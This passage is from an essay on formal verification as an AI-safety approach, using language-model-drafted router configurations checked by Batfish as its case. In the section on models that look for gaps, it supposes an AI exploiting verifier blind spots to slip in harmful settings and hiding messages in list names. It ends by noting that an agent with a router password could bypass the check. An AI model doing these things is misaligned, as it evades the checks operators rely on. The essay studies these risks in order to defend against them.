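If Batfish's model were wrong about 0.1% of configuration changes, the probability of making 500 changes without unexpected network behavior would be at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%. Raising that lower bound to 99% would require an error rate of about 0.002%.

The experiments do not give a value for ε, because neither Metha's bug count nor the tests of the self-evolving verifiers come from a random sample of real changes. An operator could estimate ε by comparing Batfish's predictions with the real forwarding tables after each change. But showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.002% would take about 150,000 changes without an error.

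Other parts of the risk are easier to calculate. Suppose Lightyear or another verifier has proved that a requirement holds with up to two failed links in a network of 50 links, and each link is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. Three or more links are then down about 0.002% of the time, or about ten minutes a year. This calculation would turn a limited proof into the kind of quantitative guarantee that the definition requires. But the independence assumption is doubtful, because one excavator can cut several cables in the same duct.

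### No tests against a model that looks for gaps

The language models in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody asked them to deceive the verifier. The rate at which a verifier accepts faulty drafts by accident is weak evidence of how it would do against a model that searches for faulty drafts it will accept. A language model that could read Batfish's source code might put a harmful setting in a line that Batfish silently ignores, or exploit a case where Batfish simulates a router incorrectly.

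In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a small proof checker is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This argument applies to the verifier but not to the router model or the specification. If the router model is wrong or the specification is incomplete, a valid proof is still misleading.

In its 2026 call, ARIA acknowledges that a specification can be incomplete and that assumptions can fail in deployment. The funded teams therefore work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team with full access to try to break it, and one week to review the results. A similar experiment with routers would give a strong language model Batfish's code and a no-transit specification, and ask it for a configuration that passes the check but leaks routes on an emulated network. The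 number of times the model succeeded would measure the loop's security much better than any result so far.

A proposer could also hide a message in a harmless configuration, for example in the names of its lists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI system could then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, so it would convey at most one bit of information. Translating a configuration comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, because the original file determines how the new one must behave. The new file's text could still vary unless a program rewrote every accepted file in a standard form. A no-transit policy leaves the proposer far more freedom, because many configurations with different behavior satisfy it.

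### Proofs about models and events in the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world. Dickson's main example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one estimate software accounts for only 20% of the risk. If perfect software removed that share, about 40% of missions would still fail.

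How well this objection applies to routers depends on the requirement. The requirement that no router announces one provider's routes to another concerns software behavior, and a proof can cover nearly all of it. Whether a hospital can always reach the emergency service also depends on cables, power supplies and hardware. No proof about the configuration would have covered the hardware fault at Google that kept a router from loading its forwarding entries.

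Ammann replies that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as it never excludes something that can really happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is imprecise but can still support a safety proof.

The dispute over repeated `match community` lines in Cisco route maps shows how this could work. Mondal and colleagues read the lines as joined by "and", while other evidence points to "or". With a sound model that allowed both readings, the verifier would accept a configuration only if it was safe under each. It would reject GPT-4's original map, perhaps unnecessarily, and accept the corrected one, without anyone having to settle what Cisco's software does. It would also reject a file that is correct only under the wrong reading, which is the more dangerous mistake.

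Batfish can ignore a line that it does not support. A cautious verifier would instead allow for anything the line might do. For example, it would assume that an unsupported condition in a route map might match any route or none, and it might still be able to prove no-transit. But if the unsupported line turned on MPLS, the verifier would have to allow for almost any forwarding path and would reject nearly every draft.

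Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, commented on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible for advanced AI. For routers, whether such a model is feasible depends on the feature being modeled.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can gather enough data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. A network's starting conditions are much simpler, consisting of its configuration files and a record of which cable goes where. No one knows in advance what other networks will announce, but Lightyear's proofs cover every possible announcement, as Ammann's reply recommends. The cable records are the weak point, because if they are outdated, the proof describes a different network from the one that is running.

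Dickson also questions how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. An operator can read the running configuration back from the router and compare it with the file the verifier accepted. This catches later manual changes, but not faulty hardware or altered router software. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, backed by tamper-resistant hardware. The problem is harder between organizations because operators keep their configurations private. A provider that wanted proof of its customer's no-transit policy would need a way to verify the policy without seeing the customer's files. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible way to do this.

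### Whether AI can build the models

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help find proofs but saw little evidence that it would help model the world, which is often the harder part. There is now some evidence for routers, because Protogeros and colleagues used coding agents in 2026 to cheaply extend a verifier's model of them.

That result does not carry over easily to Dickson's main concerns, such as predicting whether a virus would harm people. The coding agents could compare their model with a simulator or real router software hundreds of times and get the right answer within minutes each time, but biologists cannot test a dangerous virus this way.

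### Guarantees, monitoring and acceptable risk

Dickson describes the goal of guaranteed-safe AI as a failure rate of effectively zero. Martinez Suñe, who has since joined ARIA's programme, replied that the specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. The estimate of ten minutes a year for the 50-link network is a limit of this kind. It is useful despite being above zero, but only if its assumptions about link failures are right.

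Ammann also recommends monitoring a system after deployment and switching to a more cautious mode when observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is fair against claims of certainty, but a network verifier shows only that the requirements hold if its model of the network is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. After each change, a program could compare the routers' forwarding tables with Batfish's prediction and restore the old configuration if they differed. The program would have to run on the routers, because a bad configuration can cut off the engineer who wants to undo it.

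### What an easy case can say about advanced AI

Ammann recommends guaranteed-safe AI for problems where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as managing power grids, and considers it unpromising for chatbots. Router configuration is a problem of the first kind. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates defend the approach's feasibility by limiting it to "well-understood closed domains", but defend its importance by citing the need for guarantees about current or near-future AI, though Hatfield-Dodds concedes that different people often make the two claims.

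Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds also disagree about how much AI safety would gain from success in such domains. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do, and that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of cases.

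ARIA's programme has moved toward the narrower aim. It set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA has dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and is paying for eight cybersecurity projects instead.

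The drafting loop fits this newer aim better than the original one. Within the limits of the specification and the verifier's model of the router, it can keep a faulty file off a router whether the author is a careless engineer, a weak language model or a very capable one. But it restrains a language model only while the model can affect the network solely through configuration files. An agent that also has a router's password can bypass the verifier.
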